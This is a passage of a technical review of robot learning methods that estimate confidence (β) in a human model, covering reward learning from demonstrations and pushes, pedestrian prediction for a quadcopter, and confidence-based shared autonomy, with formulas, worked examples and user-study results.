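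More data thus made the robot more certain that none of its hypotheses fitted, as expected when likelihoods multiply. If each demonstration is half as likely under a high β as under near-random behaviour, 12 demonstrations together are about 4,000 times less likely.

The results differ clearly between the two conditions, but the evidence is limited. It comes from 12 people, one type of task and three features, and the researchers drew their conclusions by inspecting the beliefs, without estimating how often the method would be wrong. Results were mixed in two less favourable conditions, one in which a known feature correlated with the missing one and one in which people found the feature hard to demonstrate. In her summary of the work, Bobu leaves open how much data a robot needs to tell a missing feature from noise.

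### Beyond three features

With three possible values per weight, a robot with $d$ features has $3^d - 2^d$ different weight vectors to consider. The grid soon becomes too large:

| Features | Weight vectors | Combinations with nine values of β |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 171 |
| 4 | 65 | 585 |
| 8 | 6,305 | 56,745 |
| 12 | 527,345 | about 4.7 million |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 31 billion |

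Allowing negative weights makes the grid larger still. Adding −1 and −0.5 to the list increases the number of vectors for three features from 19 to 98. The set of sampled trajectories would probably have to grow too, since 1,500 random weight vectors cover eight dimensions much more thinly than three.

Bobu and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with Metropolis-Hastings sampling. The robot starts from a combination of θ and β and proposes a small random change. If the new combination has a higher posterior probability, the robot always accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one. Over many steps, the fraction of steps spent near each combination approximates the posterior, so the robot can concentrate on plausible combinations instead of evaluating every combination on a grid.

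Taking the ratio removes only one of the two difficult sums. The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels because it is the same for both combinations of θ and β. The Boltzmann denominator depends on θ and β, so it remains in the ratio, and the robot still needs a way to approximate its sum over trajectories.

Metropolis-Hastings is already practical for inferring the weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker et al.) used it in simulation with eight features and ten demonstrations. In the paper's study with 12 people, the robot drew new samples after every answer, so each question could take the previous answers into account. However, the paper set the rationality values in advance instead of inferring them.

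For the sum over trajectories, a better-founded method than the 1,500 optimised paths is *importance sampling*. The robot draws $N$ trajectories from a distribution $q$ whose density it can calculate and divides each score by that density:

$$\int e^{-\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\bar{\mathbf{x}})}\,d\bar{\mathbf{x}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\mathbf{x}_i)}}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)}$$

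Dividing by $q$ corrects for trajectories that $q$ produces too often. This would not work with the optimiser's output, because nobody has a formula for its $q$. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues use importance sampling, look for the single best-fitting θ, and tune the rationality values on simulated validation data.

The sum over trajectories remains a bottleneck in recent work. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the main computational challenge in maximum-entropy methods. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) describes generating a representative set of non-optimal trajectories as a key difficulty and proposes a way to weight each trajectory. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) avoids the sum by fitting a model that infers the person's goal directly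 from the demonstration.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* goes furthest in scaling up Bayesian inference about rewards. It trains a neural network to output an approximate posterior instead of drawing samples. Its likelihood compares each action with the others available at that moment, so the sum over actions is short when there are only a few. A robot arm has a continuous range of actions, which would make the sum difficult again. In 100 random grid worlds, the true reward lay within the method's 90% credible interval in 90% of states, compared with 52% for an earlier method of the same kind. The method also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels. Like most current Bayesian methods, it requires the designer to specify β, and the paper leaves joint inference of β to future work.

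To estimate confidence without a grid, a designer can also fit a single weight vector with unconstrained length and use that length as the estimate of β. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same equivalence between length and β to handle demonstrators who are more or less random than the learner assumes.

For a fixed set of sampled trajectories, the log-likelihood is a concave function of this vector, so an ordinary optimiser can find the maximum even with many features. Its length grows without limit if the demonstration scores better than every sampled trajectory under some set of weights, so the designer has to cap it or add a prior, and should keep the weights non-negative where the features require it. This shortcut returns a single value of β without the spread of the belief, so it does not show whether other weights with a much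 higher β would explain the demonstration almost as well.

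## Estimating confidence from a single push

The robot has far less time to calculate after a push than after a recorded demonstration, because the person pushes while the arm is moving and expects the rest of the movement to improve. Bobu and colleagues wanted the robot to sense a push, learn from it and replan, ideally 60 times a second, or about every 17 milliseconds.

The joint update over θ and β is too slow to run after each push. With demonstrations, the robot prepares its 1,500 comparison trajectories in advance and reuses the sums over them. With a push, the robot compares it with the other pushes the person could have given at that moment, and the effect of each depends on the path the arm is following. That path changes whenever the robot replans, so the robot would have to recompute the sums after each push, for every combination of θ and β.

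*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes learning from pushes as a planning problem in which the person's weights are a hidden part of the situation. The paper reports that existing solvers for such problems needed more than a second to solve even a toy example exactly. Its robot therefore keeps only a single best estimate of the weights and shifts it by the change in feature values. When the features are adequate, this performs only slightly worse than keeping a full belief. In a simulation with one unknown weight, the normalised regret, a measure of how far the robot fell short of ideal behaviour, was 0.62 with the single estimate and 0.55 with a full belief over two candidate weights.

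A single estimate of the weights, however, cannot represent uncertainty about the features. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu and colleagues introduced a way to estimate β from one push without first estimating θ. They developed it further in their 2020 paper.

### How a push bends the planned path

The robot measures a push as a set of torques, one at each joint, written $u$. To compare the push with its objectives, it first converts the push into a trajectory:

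$$\mathbf{x}_D = \mathbf{x}_R + \mu A^{-1}\tilde{u}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_R$ is the planned trajectory and $\mathbf{x}_D$ is the deformed one, which the robot treats as the path the person wanted. The vector $\tilde{u}$ has an entry for every joint at every time step. It contains the push at the moment of contact and zeros at every other time step. The number $\mu$ sets the size of the deformation, and the matrix $A$ sets its shape by linking each point on the path to its neighbours.

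Suppose a path has three movable points between a fixed start and a fixed goal, and $A$ penalises stretching between neighbouring points. A push that moves the middle point down by 2 cm also moves the point on each side down by 1 cm. If $A$ did not couple neighbouring points, only the middle point would move and the path would have a spike. Bobu and colleagues used a matrix that penalises acceleration instead, which produces a smoother bend.

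The robot can now evaluate its features on the deformed path. The resulting values, $\Phi_D = \Phi(\mathbf{x}_D)$, describe the effect of the push in terms of those features.

### The smallest push with the same effect

The method assumes that a person wants a good trajectory but also wants to push the robot with little effort. The cost of a push is therefore $\theta^\top\Phi(\mathbf{x}_D) + \lambda\lVert u\rVert^2$, where $\lVert u\rVert$ is the size of the push and $\lambda$ is a constant. Putting this cost into the Boltzmann model gives a probability for every push, but that probability still depends on θ.

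To remove θ, Bobu and colleagues assume that the person decides in two steps, first choosing the feature values they want and then choosing a push that produces them. The robot therefore compares the actual push only with others that would have produced the same $\Phi_D$. All of these pushes have the same value of $\theta^\top\Phi_D$, whatever θ is, so that term cancels and only the effort remains:

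$$P(u \mid \Phi_D,\beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\lambda\lVert u\rVert^2}}{\int_{\mathcal{U}_\Phi} e^{-\beta\lambda\lVert \bar u\rVert^2}\,d\bar u}$$

The set $\mathcal{U}_\Phi$ contains every push that yields $\Phi_D$. Integrating over this set is awkward, so the method integrates over all pushes and heavily penalizes those that miss the target feature values. It then applies the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the cost in the exponent with a bowl-shaped quadratic around the cost's lowest point. The result is a Gaussian integral, which has a known solution.

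The lowest point is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u'} \lVert u'\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi(\mathbf{x}_R + \mu A^{-1}\tilde{u}') = \Phi_D$$

If $k$ is the number of joints, the log-likelihood becomes, up to a constant,

$$\log P(u \mid \Phi_D,\beta) \approx -\beta\lambda\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\big) + \frac{k}{2}\log\beta$$

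The first term lowers the likelihood of a high β in proportion to the wasted effort, while the second term favours a high β. Setting the slope with respect to β to zero gives the estimate:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

Under the Gaussian approximation, a person with confidence β wastes $k/2\beta$ of effort on average, and the formula gives the β for which this average equals the observed waste. The estimate is never negative, because $u^*$ is the smallest push that meets the condition. If the person wastes no effort, the estimate is infinite unless the designer adds a prior on β.

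This example uses invented numbers, with $k = 7$ and $\lambda = 1$. The robot has a feature for distance to the table, and the person pushes the arm in different directions and with different amounts of force.

| Push | $\lVert u\rVert^2$ | $\lVert u^*\rVert^2$ | $\hat\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost straight toward the table | 10 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Mostly sideways | 10 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Almost straight, twice as hard | 40 | 36 | 0.88 |
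| Mostly sideways, half as hard | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

A person who wanted only the change in table distance that the first push produced could hardly have achieved it with less effort. The second push is as strong but lowers the cup only slightly. Someone who wanted only that could have pushed far more lightly, so the person probably wanted something else.

If the feature changes in proportion to the push, the smallest push, $u^*$, is the component of the actual push in the direction that changes the feature most. The rest of the push does not affect the feature. In the space of joint torques, the first push is about 18 degrees from that direction and the second about 63 degrees.

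The last two rows show a weakness of the formula, which is that it measures the amount of wasted effort rather than the fraction wasted. Doubling the force in the same direction therefore divides β̂ by four, and a light, mostly sideways push can get a higher β̂ than a firm push almost straight toward the table. Calibrating on real pushes adjusts for how hard people push on average, but not for differences between gentle and forceful users.

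The robot finds $u^*$ by solving an optimisation problem with a standard software package. The solver can return a poor answer if it starts from a bad guess. Bobu and colleagues got reasonable results by starting from a guess that does not meet the condition, such as no push at all. If the solver returns a push larger than the true minimum, the robot underestimates the person's wasted effort, so β̂ is too high.

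### A separate estimate for each feature

So far the example has had only one feature. With several, if the robot looked for the smallest push that reproduces all the feature values at once, it would treat every accidental change as intended. Suppose a push has a downward component of 3 and a sideways component of 1, so its squared size is 10. The first brings the cup closer to the table and the second moves it away from the laptop. No smaller push would reproduce both changes, so the robot would find no waste and be completely confident that the person meant both.

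Bobu and colleagues instead calculate β̂ separately for each feature, because people tend to change more than one feature by accident. In the example, the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 9 for the table feature, which gives a β̂ of 3.5, and 1 for the laptop feature, which gives 0.39. The push is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table but a poor way to avoid the laptop, so the robot has reason to learn only about the table. If the person had wanted the arm farther from their body and the robot had no feature for that, both estimates could have been low. Computation grows linearly with the number of features, and the robot can run the calculations in parallel.

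Losey and colleagues had tried a simpler remedy for accidental changes, in which the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. They tested it with 12 people who physically corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot changed the weights for table distance and cup angle in the wrong direction significantly less often than when it updated every weight, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. However, when only the table distance needed correcting, the robot's final path matched the desired distance less well.

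That rule also always updates some weight. If the person is correcting something the robot has no feature for, the robot still updates the weight of whichever known feature happened to change most. With separate confidence estimates, it can leave every weight almost unchanged.

If a push is an efficient way to change several features, its efficiency cannot show which one the person meant. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They propose that the person move objects in the scene while the robot repeats the same motion, so that only the moved object can explain the change. In one test, an irrelevant cup stood next to a laptop that the arm had to avoid. None of the models they compared could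 attribute the preference to the laptop from arm movements alone. With examples in which the laptop moved instead, one model learned a feature close to the correct one. The researchers produced these examples themselves and have not yet run a user study.

### Scaling the weight update

The estimate β̂ is a number between zero and infinity, and the robot needs a rule for how much to learn at each value. Bobu and colleagues add a variable $E$ that equals 1 if some objective in the hypothesis space explains the push and 0 if none does. Their 2018 paper calls this variable relevance and writes it as $r$. The robot cannot observe $E$, but it can treat β̂ as evidence of its value.

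To learn how β̂ relates to $E$, the researchers collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew which value of $E$ applied. They then fitted a chi-squared distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to the values of β̂ for each case. Every feature has its own pair of curves. When the robot observes a new β̂, it applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(E \mid \hat\beta) \propto P(\hat\beta \mid E)\,P(E)$$

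The prior $P(E)$ gives both cases equal probability. If, at the observed β̂, the curve for poorly explained pushes is nine times as high as the curve for well-explained ones, the probability that $E = 1$ is 10%.

The robot also needs a model of how feature values arise in each case. If $E = 1$, the person chose them because they have a low cost under θ, so they carry information about the weights. If $E = 0$, they do not depend on θ, and the model treats them as Gaussian noise around the values of the planned trajectory. The robot assumes that the true weights are probably close to its current estimate $\hat\theta$ and looks for the most probable new weights. Writing $\Delta\Phi = \Phi_D - \Phi(\mathbf{x}_R)$ for the change in feature values and $p$ for $P(E=1\mid\hat\beta)$, the result is

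$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\,w\,\Delta\Phi, \qquad w = \frac{p\,e^{-\hat\theta'^\top\Delta\Phi}}{p\,e^{-\hat\theta'^\top\Delta\Phi} + (1-p)\,g(\Delta\Phi)}$$

where $g$ is the density of the Gaussian noise. Its width depends on a constant $\nu$, which the designer has to tune along with $\lambda$. The factor $w$ is the probability that the push is well explained, after taking into account both β̂ and the change in feature values. Since the new weights appear on both sides of the equation, the robot solves it numerically.

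If the robot is certain that $E = 1$, then $p = 1$, the second term in the denominator disappears and $w = 1$. The update becomes the ordinary rule, $\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\,\Delta\Phi$. Methods that use this rule therefore assume, in effect, that the robot's features can explain every push. If the robot is certain that $E = 0$, then $w = 0$ and the weights do not change.

Between these extremes, the robot learns a fraction of what it otherwise would. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that a single table weight starts at zero, the step size is 1, a push lowers the table feature by 0.5, and $\nu = 1$. The ordinary rule raises the weight to 0.5. The scaled rule raises it to 0.48 when $p = 0.9$, but only to 0.11 when $p = 0.1$. When $p = 0.1$, $w$ is 0.21, about twice $p$, because the size of the feature change also counts as evidence and here slightly favours the first explanation.

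This gradual scaling means a robot can still learn something wrong from a push it has low confidence in. Repeated pushes of the same kind can add up, since each one moves the weights a little further.

### Testing the estimate on recorded pushes

Before letting the robot learn from β̂, Bobu and colleagues checked whether β̂ differs between well-explained and poorly explained pushes. They had 12 people correct a seven-jointed JACO arm carrying a cup. Each participant had to change a specified feature, such as the cup's angle or its distance to the table or the person, with a single intervention as the arm moved. The arm did not learn during this study, but followed a fixed path and yielded somewhat like a spring when someone pushed it.

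Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known only some of the features. The same push toward the table was well explained when the robot had a table feature and poorly explained when it did not. This design helps rule out the possibility that one group of people pushed more carefully than the other.

Well-explained pushes had a significantly higher β̂ on average (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). β̂ was close to zero for poorly explained pushes. It varied widely for well-explained ones, which the researchers attribute to differences in how well people performed the correction. A high β̂ is therefore fairly good evidence that the robot has the relevant feature, but a low β̂ may come from a clumsy push rather than a missing feature.

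The small effect size supports this caution. An F value of 9.91 with 521 degrees of freedom corresponds to only about 2% of the variance in β̂. This percentage tends to understate the effect, because β̂ becomes very large whenever the wasted effort is close to zero, but it still suggests that one push often leaves considerable doubt.

The recordings also showed why the robot needs a check like this. Even poorly explained pushes changed the known features appreciably, so the ordinary rule would have updated the weights in response.

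Evidence from outside the push, such as when the person intervened, might reduce the remaining doubt. The estimate β̂ does not use this timing. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people to see what it adds. Their method compares the corrected path with the one it replaced, and also compares moments in the robot's behaviour leading up to the intervention. The first comparison was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal and the second for forecasting corrections, while combining them worked well for both. Whether timing also helps to detect a missing feature is an open question.

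### Learning from pushes during the task

A second study with 12 people tested the complete method while the robot was learning. Bobu and colleagues compared two versions of the robot, one that used the ordinary update rule and one that scaled the update according to β̂. They also varied whether the robot had the feature that the person had to correct, which gave a two-by-two design with four tasks:

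| Task | Fault to correct | Does the robot have the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup too high above the table | Yes |
| 2 | Cup too high above the table | No |
| 3 | Cup held at the wrong angle | Yes |
| 4 | Cup held at the wrong angle | No |

The participants did not know how either version worked. For each task, they watched the faulty movement and then the desired one, so everyone taught the same objective. After a practice round, they completed two recorded rounds and answered a questionnaire, then repeated the procedure with the other version. In tasks 2 and 4, the researchers also asked them to correct any other unwanted changes in the arm's path.

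The trajectory optimiser was too slow for the planned 60 cycles a second. Once the robot had registered a push, it ignored further pushes until it had finished replanning. The person would then stop pushing when they felt the arm change course.

The main measure was regret, here the difference in feature values between the ideal trajectory and the one the arm followed. With estimated β, regret was significantly lower on the poorly explained tasks (p = 0.001) but not significantly different on the well-explained tasks (p = 0.9991). The researchers also measured the total distance the weights moved during a task, since a long path suggests that the robot learned something and then had to unlearn it. With estimated β, this path was significantly shorter on the poorly explained tasks (p = 0.0025) but not significantly different on the well-explained tasks (p = 0.1584).

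In the questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with estimated β (p = 0.0046). They did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.348) or at understanding how they wanted it done (p = 0.46).

These answers fit what the method can do, because in tasks 2 and 4 the robot had no weight for the thing people wanted to change, so neither version could learn the right behaviour. The version with estimated β avoided learning something wrong, but it did not learn the missing preference. A person who wants the cup upright may have to correct its angle again next time. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* named this limitation and suggested that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) took that step in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, where the robot asks the person to teach it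 a new feature when β̂ is low.

The study is weaker evidence for how well the method would work elsewhere. The curves that relate β̂ to $E$ came from the earlier recordings, which used the same kind of arm and also included corrections to table distance and cup angle. A robot with a new feature would first need labelled pushes for that feature. The two versions performed almost identically on the well-explained tasks, but a comparison with 12 people cannot rule out a small loss from the extra caution.

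Later work suggests that this loss can matter when people push imprecisely. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network in advance to adjust the ordinary update rule to tolerate noisy corrections. They compared it with the method of Bobu and colleagues, which discounts any input that does not match a known feature. They warn that this method may therefore learn nothing from a very noisy person. In their simulations, every method had all the features it needed, so discounting pushes could help only by filtering out accidental or clumsy ones.

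When 12 people corrected a real robot arm, StROL had significantly lower regret and needed less correction time than either the confidence-based method or the rule that updates one feature at a time. With those two methods, some participants spent a long time correcting the arm without much improvement, and others gave up after a few attempts. StROL had the advantage of likely preferences and a model of human error that its designers supplied beforehand. When they gave it the wrong preferences in a simulated arm task, it did no better than the confidence-based method.

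## Tracking confidence while a person walks or steers

A person who walks across a room or steers a robot arm produces a series of small actions, and the robot can update its confidence after each one, whereas a demonstration or a push gives it a single piece of evidence. In both settings, the robot usually compares the actions with a short list of goals, such as places the person might walk to or objects they might want the arm to reach. The person's goal may be missing from that list, or the robot may not know about an obstacle that the person can see.

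### Predicting where someone will walk

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, studied a small quadcopter that has to cross a room without hitting a person who is walking there. The robot assumes that the person is heading for a goal $g$ by the most direct route, and it applies the Boltzmann model to each step:

$$P(u\mid x;\beta,g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;g)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u';g)}}, \qquad Q(x,u;g) = -\lVert u\rVert - \lVert x+u-g\rVert$$

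Here $x$ is the person's position, $u$ is the next step, and $Q$ is minus the length of the shortest route to the goal that begins with that step. The denominator covers only the steps available at that moment, so the robot can compute it exactly, without sampling the 1,500 trajectories that a demonstration required.

After each step, the robot updates its belief about β by Bayes' rule. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β on a logarithmic scale. If the person might be heading for one of several known goals, the robot can keep a joint belief over the goal and β. When that takes too much computation, it can instead keep a single running estimate of the goal and a full belief about β alone.

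A walker may follow the robot's model for a while and then stop following it, so the robot also has to discount old evidence. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, extended the method, and Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, combines the two papers in a chapter of her thesis. There the robot assumes that between steps β keeps its value with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes a new one from the initial distribution $b_0$:

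$$b_{\text{next}}(\beta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,b(\beta) + \varepsilon\,b_0(\beta)$$

In an example with invented numbers, a person can step one metre in any of eight directions, the goal is far away, and the robot considers three β values, 0.1, 1 and 10, which start out equally probable. At β = 10, a step straight toward the goal has a probability of about 90%, and a step at right angles to that direction has a probability of about 0.004%. At β = 0.1, the probabilities are about 14% and 12%. The person takes ten steps straight toward the goal and then one step sideways to avoid a spill.

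| | Probability of β = 10 after ten straight steps | After the sideways step |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting of old evidence | more than 99.99% | 98.7% |
| Discounting with ε = 0.1 | 98% | 0.4% |

Discounting lets a single sideways step sharply lower the robot's confidence, as it should, even after ten ordinary steps that would otherwise outweigh it. A larger ε makes the robot react faster but limits how confident it can become when the model is right.

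### From low confidence to a wider berth

To predict where the person will be, the robot starts from their current position, calculates the probability of each possible step, and repeats this from every position they could have reached. It does this for each value of β and averages the results, weighted by how likely it believes each value is. Nearly all the probability stays in a narrow corridor leading to the goal when β is high, but it spreads out in every direction when β is low. In the spill scenario, the prediction widened as the person turned aside but was still skewed toward the known goal because the robot still gave its model some weight.

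The planner rejects any point on the quadcopter's path where the probability of a collision exceeds a threshold, which Fisac and colleagues set at 1%. A collision means flying within a square 30 cm wide centred on the person. The planner enlarges this square by the largest distance the real quadcopter can stray from its planned path, which it gets from an existing method called FaSTrack. A wider prediction of where the person will go puts more of the room above the threshold, so the quadcopter takes a longer route.

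Even at low confidence, the planner may treat distant positions as free although the person could easily reach them. The model draws each step independently, so at low β it describes someone who keeps changing direction. Such a walker typically ends up about three metres away after nine one-metre steps, and more than eight metres away well under 1% of the time. A person who walks steadily toward a goal the robot does not know about covers the full nine metres, and the robot has to correct its plan as the person approaches. Bajcsy notes that the further ahead the robot looks, the smaller the share of the *forward reachable set* that exceeds the 1% threshold. This set contains every position the person could physically reach in a given time. She suggests using this share to choose the threshold and the replanning interval together.

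### Walkers, a coffee spill and an unknown goal

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people with a motion-capture system. They replayed the recordings while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. The quadcopter used either an inferred β, a fixed low β of 0.05 or a fixed high β of 10. They also flew a real quadcopter around a person as a demonstration.

When people walked straight to a goal in the robot's model, the three versions were about equally safe and fast. Inferring β therefore didn't noticeably reduce safety or speed when the model was adequate.

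In the second scenario, people had to step around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model. The robot that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its destination sooner than either robot with a fixed β. Both fixed-β robots came closer to the person. The high-β robot kept predicting that the person would walk straight to the goal. The low-β robot's poor result is more surprising, since its confidence in the model was always low. The thinly spread predictions described above may be part of the reason, but Fisac and colleagues did not test this.

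In the third scenario, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the robot's list of goals. All three robots kept similar distances from the person, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster because it could fly efficiently during the first two legs and needed to fly cautiously only on the third.

These results come from replayed walks, so nobody could react to the simulated quadcopter. The comparison also used two extreme values of β. A carefully chosen middle value might have done better than either, but it still would not have adapted during the walk.

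### What the safety guarantee assumes

Fisac and colleagues describe their trajectories as collision-free with arbitrarily high probability. In a later paper, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues say that this holds "to a good approximation", and Bajcsy's thesis states that the method cannot provide a strong safety certificate. The more cautious wording is justified because only part of the calculation is a worst-case analysis.

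FaSTrack bounds how far the quadcopter can stray from its plan, provided that disturbances such as wind stay within a set limit. Safety also depends on predicting the person's movements. For this, the quadcopter needs accurate measurements of the person's position, which the motion-capture system supplied about 235 times a second. It also assumes that the person does not react to it and that some value of β describes their movements adequately.

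The planner approximates the collision probability of a whole path by using the probability at its riskiest moment. If ten moments each carry a 1% risk, it assigns the path a 1% risk, although the total could be as high as 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to compensate. But having a safe plan now does not ensure that the robot will still find one a second later.

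Another chapter of Bajcsy's thesis drops the assumption that people ignore the robot. It covers a car merging into traffic, where the other driver may make room or expect the robot to do so. The robot infers both β and which role the driver has taken, then leaves manoeuvres that now seem very improbable out of its safety calculation. If the driver fits neither role, confidence falls and the robot goes back to guarding against everything the driver could physically do. In simulation and on recorded traffic, the robot was less cautious than one that always guards against the worst case.

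### Faster predictions for several people

The early pedestrian systems were slow because they calculated a probability for every position on a grid. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaced this calculation with 8,192 simulated walkers, or *particles*. For each particle, the computer draws a goal and a β from the current belief and simulates a series of steps. A graphics processor can move all the particles at once. Predicting ten steps ahead for one person took 8 milliseconds, about 300 times faster than a plain implementation of the same method on an ordinary processor.

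They tested it with a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, where people walked between goals in an order not given to the robot. With five people and 21 possible goals, the system updated its predictions 11 times a second, and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. With two people and a different planner, it reached 1.1 metres per second.

The older problems remained despite the speed. With several people in the room, the predictions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. The researchers therefore ruled out fast movement in the predictions for anyone standing still, and reset the belief whenever someone left a goal. There were also near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. People often changed course because of the robot, which the predictions did not account for. The experiments show that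 real-time confidence tracking is feasible for a small group, but they did not include a fixed-β comparison, so it is unclear how much the confidence estimate itself contributed.

*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) applies the same idea to road traffic. The robot keeps a belief about how well a model predicts other vehicles' accelerations and updates that belief from the most recent time steps. The β scale is reversed here, so the robot ignores the model when β is infinite.

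### Dividing control of a robot arm

In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot with a joystick or keyboard while the robot guesses what they are trying to do and helps. A common method, policy blending, mixes the person's command with the robot's own:

$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{person}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

The number α is the person's share of control. If the person is trying to do a task the robot does not know about, the robot helps with the wrong one and the person has to counteract it.

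Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, let confidence determine α. The robot has a set of known *intents*, each with its own cost function. For reaching a goal, the cost can be the distance to that goal, added up along the path. For a skill such as pouring, it can be a neural network trained on demonstrations. For each intent θ, the robot asks how costly the movement so far has been:

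$$\hat\beta_\theta = \frac{tk}{2\,(\lambda + D_\theta)}, \qquad D_\theta = C_\theta(\text{path so far}) + C_\theta(\text{best way to finish}) - C_\theta(\text{best full path})$$

Here $t$ is the number of time steps so far, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the robot's action, and $D_\theta$ is the extra cost of the path so far if θ was the intent throughout. The constant $\lambda$ comes from a prior on β and keeps the estimate finite when there is no extra cost. The formula is much like the one for pushes, but uses extra cost in place of wasted effort. Its numerator grows with time because even a good operator accumulates small errors.

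The robot picks the most probable intent and sets α to $1/\hat\beta$ for that intent, capped at 1. The robot therefore contributes nothing until β̂ exceeds 1. Because β̂ depends on the units of the cost function, a designer has to scale the costs so that 1 is a sensible point for the robot to start helping.

This example uses invented numbers, with $t = 10$, $k = 7$ and $\lambda = 5$. The robot's model includes a green goal and a purple goal, but the person may want a red goal that is missing from the model.

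| The person is steering toward | Extra cost for green | Extra cost for purple | β̂ for green | β̂ for purple | Person's share of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The green goal | 2 | 65 | 5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| The unknown red goal | 45 | 95 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 100% |

If the robot instead fixed β at 1 and based its help on the probability of each known goal, it would take over and steer toward green in both cases. In the second row, as in the earlier examples with a fixed β, only the ratio between the two bad explanations would matter. Considering only the exponential part of the likelihood, green would be $e^{50}$ times as probable as purple, so its probability would be practically 100%.

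Zurek and colleagues observed this effect when they steered a simulated arm along an ideal path to an unknown goal. The probability of one known goal quickly rose to 1, which would have left the person with no control, but the confidence in both known goals stayed low enough for the person to keep full control.

### Handing back control and learning the new task

If β̂ is below a threshold for every known intent, the robot concludes that the person's intent is missing from its set. It has already stopped interfering by then, so it can watch the person do the task unaided. A recording of a blended movement would partly reflect the robot's wrong guess. The robot then asks for a few demonstrations and trains a neural network on them as the cost function for the new intent. It adds this cost function to its set and computes β̂ for it as it does for the others. Computation grows in proportion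 to the number of intents, although the robot can plan for them in parallel.

This response adds a whole task, including the desired behaviour, whereas a robot that learns from demonstrations or pushes may need only one more feature.

The researchers first tested the method themselves by steering a simulated seven-jointed JACO arm with eight keys. The robot updated its confidence twice a second. They compared the method with a version of policy blending that helps more as the arm gets closer to the predicted goal. When the operator steered toward a goal the robot knew, its confidence in that goal rose and it gradually took over. In two other tasks, the operator steered toward a goal the robot didn't know or poured out a cup, and both paths passed near a known goal. Policy blending took control and pulled the arm toward the wrong goal, while the confidence-based robot left the operator in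 charge. Once this robot had learned the new intents, its confidence in them rose during the movement and it began to help.

Eleven people then did the same three tasks in the simulator because the COVID-19 pandemic prevented a study with a real arm. Each participant worked without assistance, with policy blending, and with the confidence-based method. For the two unknown tasks, they used the confidence-based method before and after giving five demonstrations of each. The researchers measured effort by counting key presses and error by the difference from a reference path.

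For the known goal, the confidence-based method required significantly less effort (p < 0.0001) and produced less error (p = 0.0013) than no assistance, and it performed about as well as policy blending. For the unknown tasks before learning, it required less effort (p = 0.0005) and produced less error (p = 0.005) than policy blending. Its results on these tasks were practically the same as with no assistance, because the robot was not intervening.

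After learning, participants pressed fewer keys than without assistance (p < 0.0001). Assistance reduced effort but not error for the new goal, which is easy to reach by hand, and improved performance more broadly for pouring. For the unknown tasks, participants' questionnaire ratings were poor for every method except the confidence-based one after learning. Like the participants who pushed a robot arm, they gave the method little credit for only avoiding a mistake.

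Smoothness alone would have been a misleading measure. On the pouring task, policy blending produced the smoothest movements, apparently because it forced people to the wrong goal and kept them from pouring.

The study had only eleven participants, ten of them men aged 20 to 30, and most had a technical background. They gave their demonstrations at a fixed point, so the study did not measure how reliably the robot would recognise by itself that it should ask. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very unsteady operator doing a known task could look like someone doing a new one.

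### Newer ways to measure confidence in an intent

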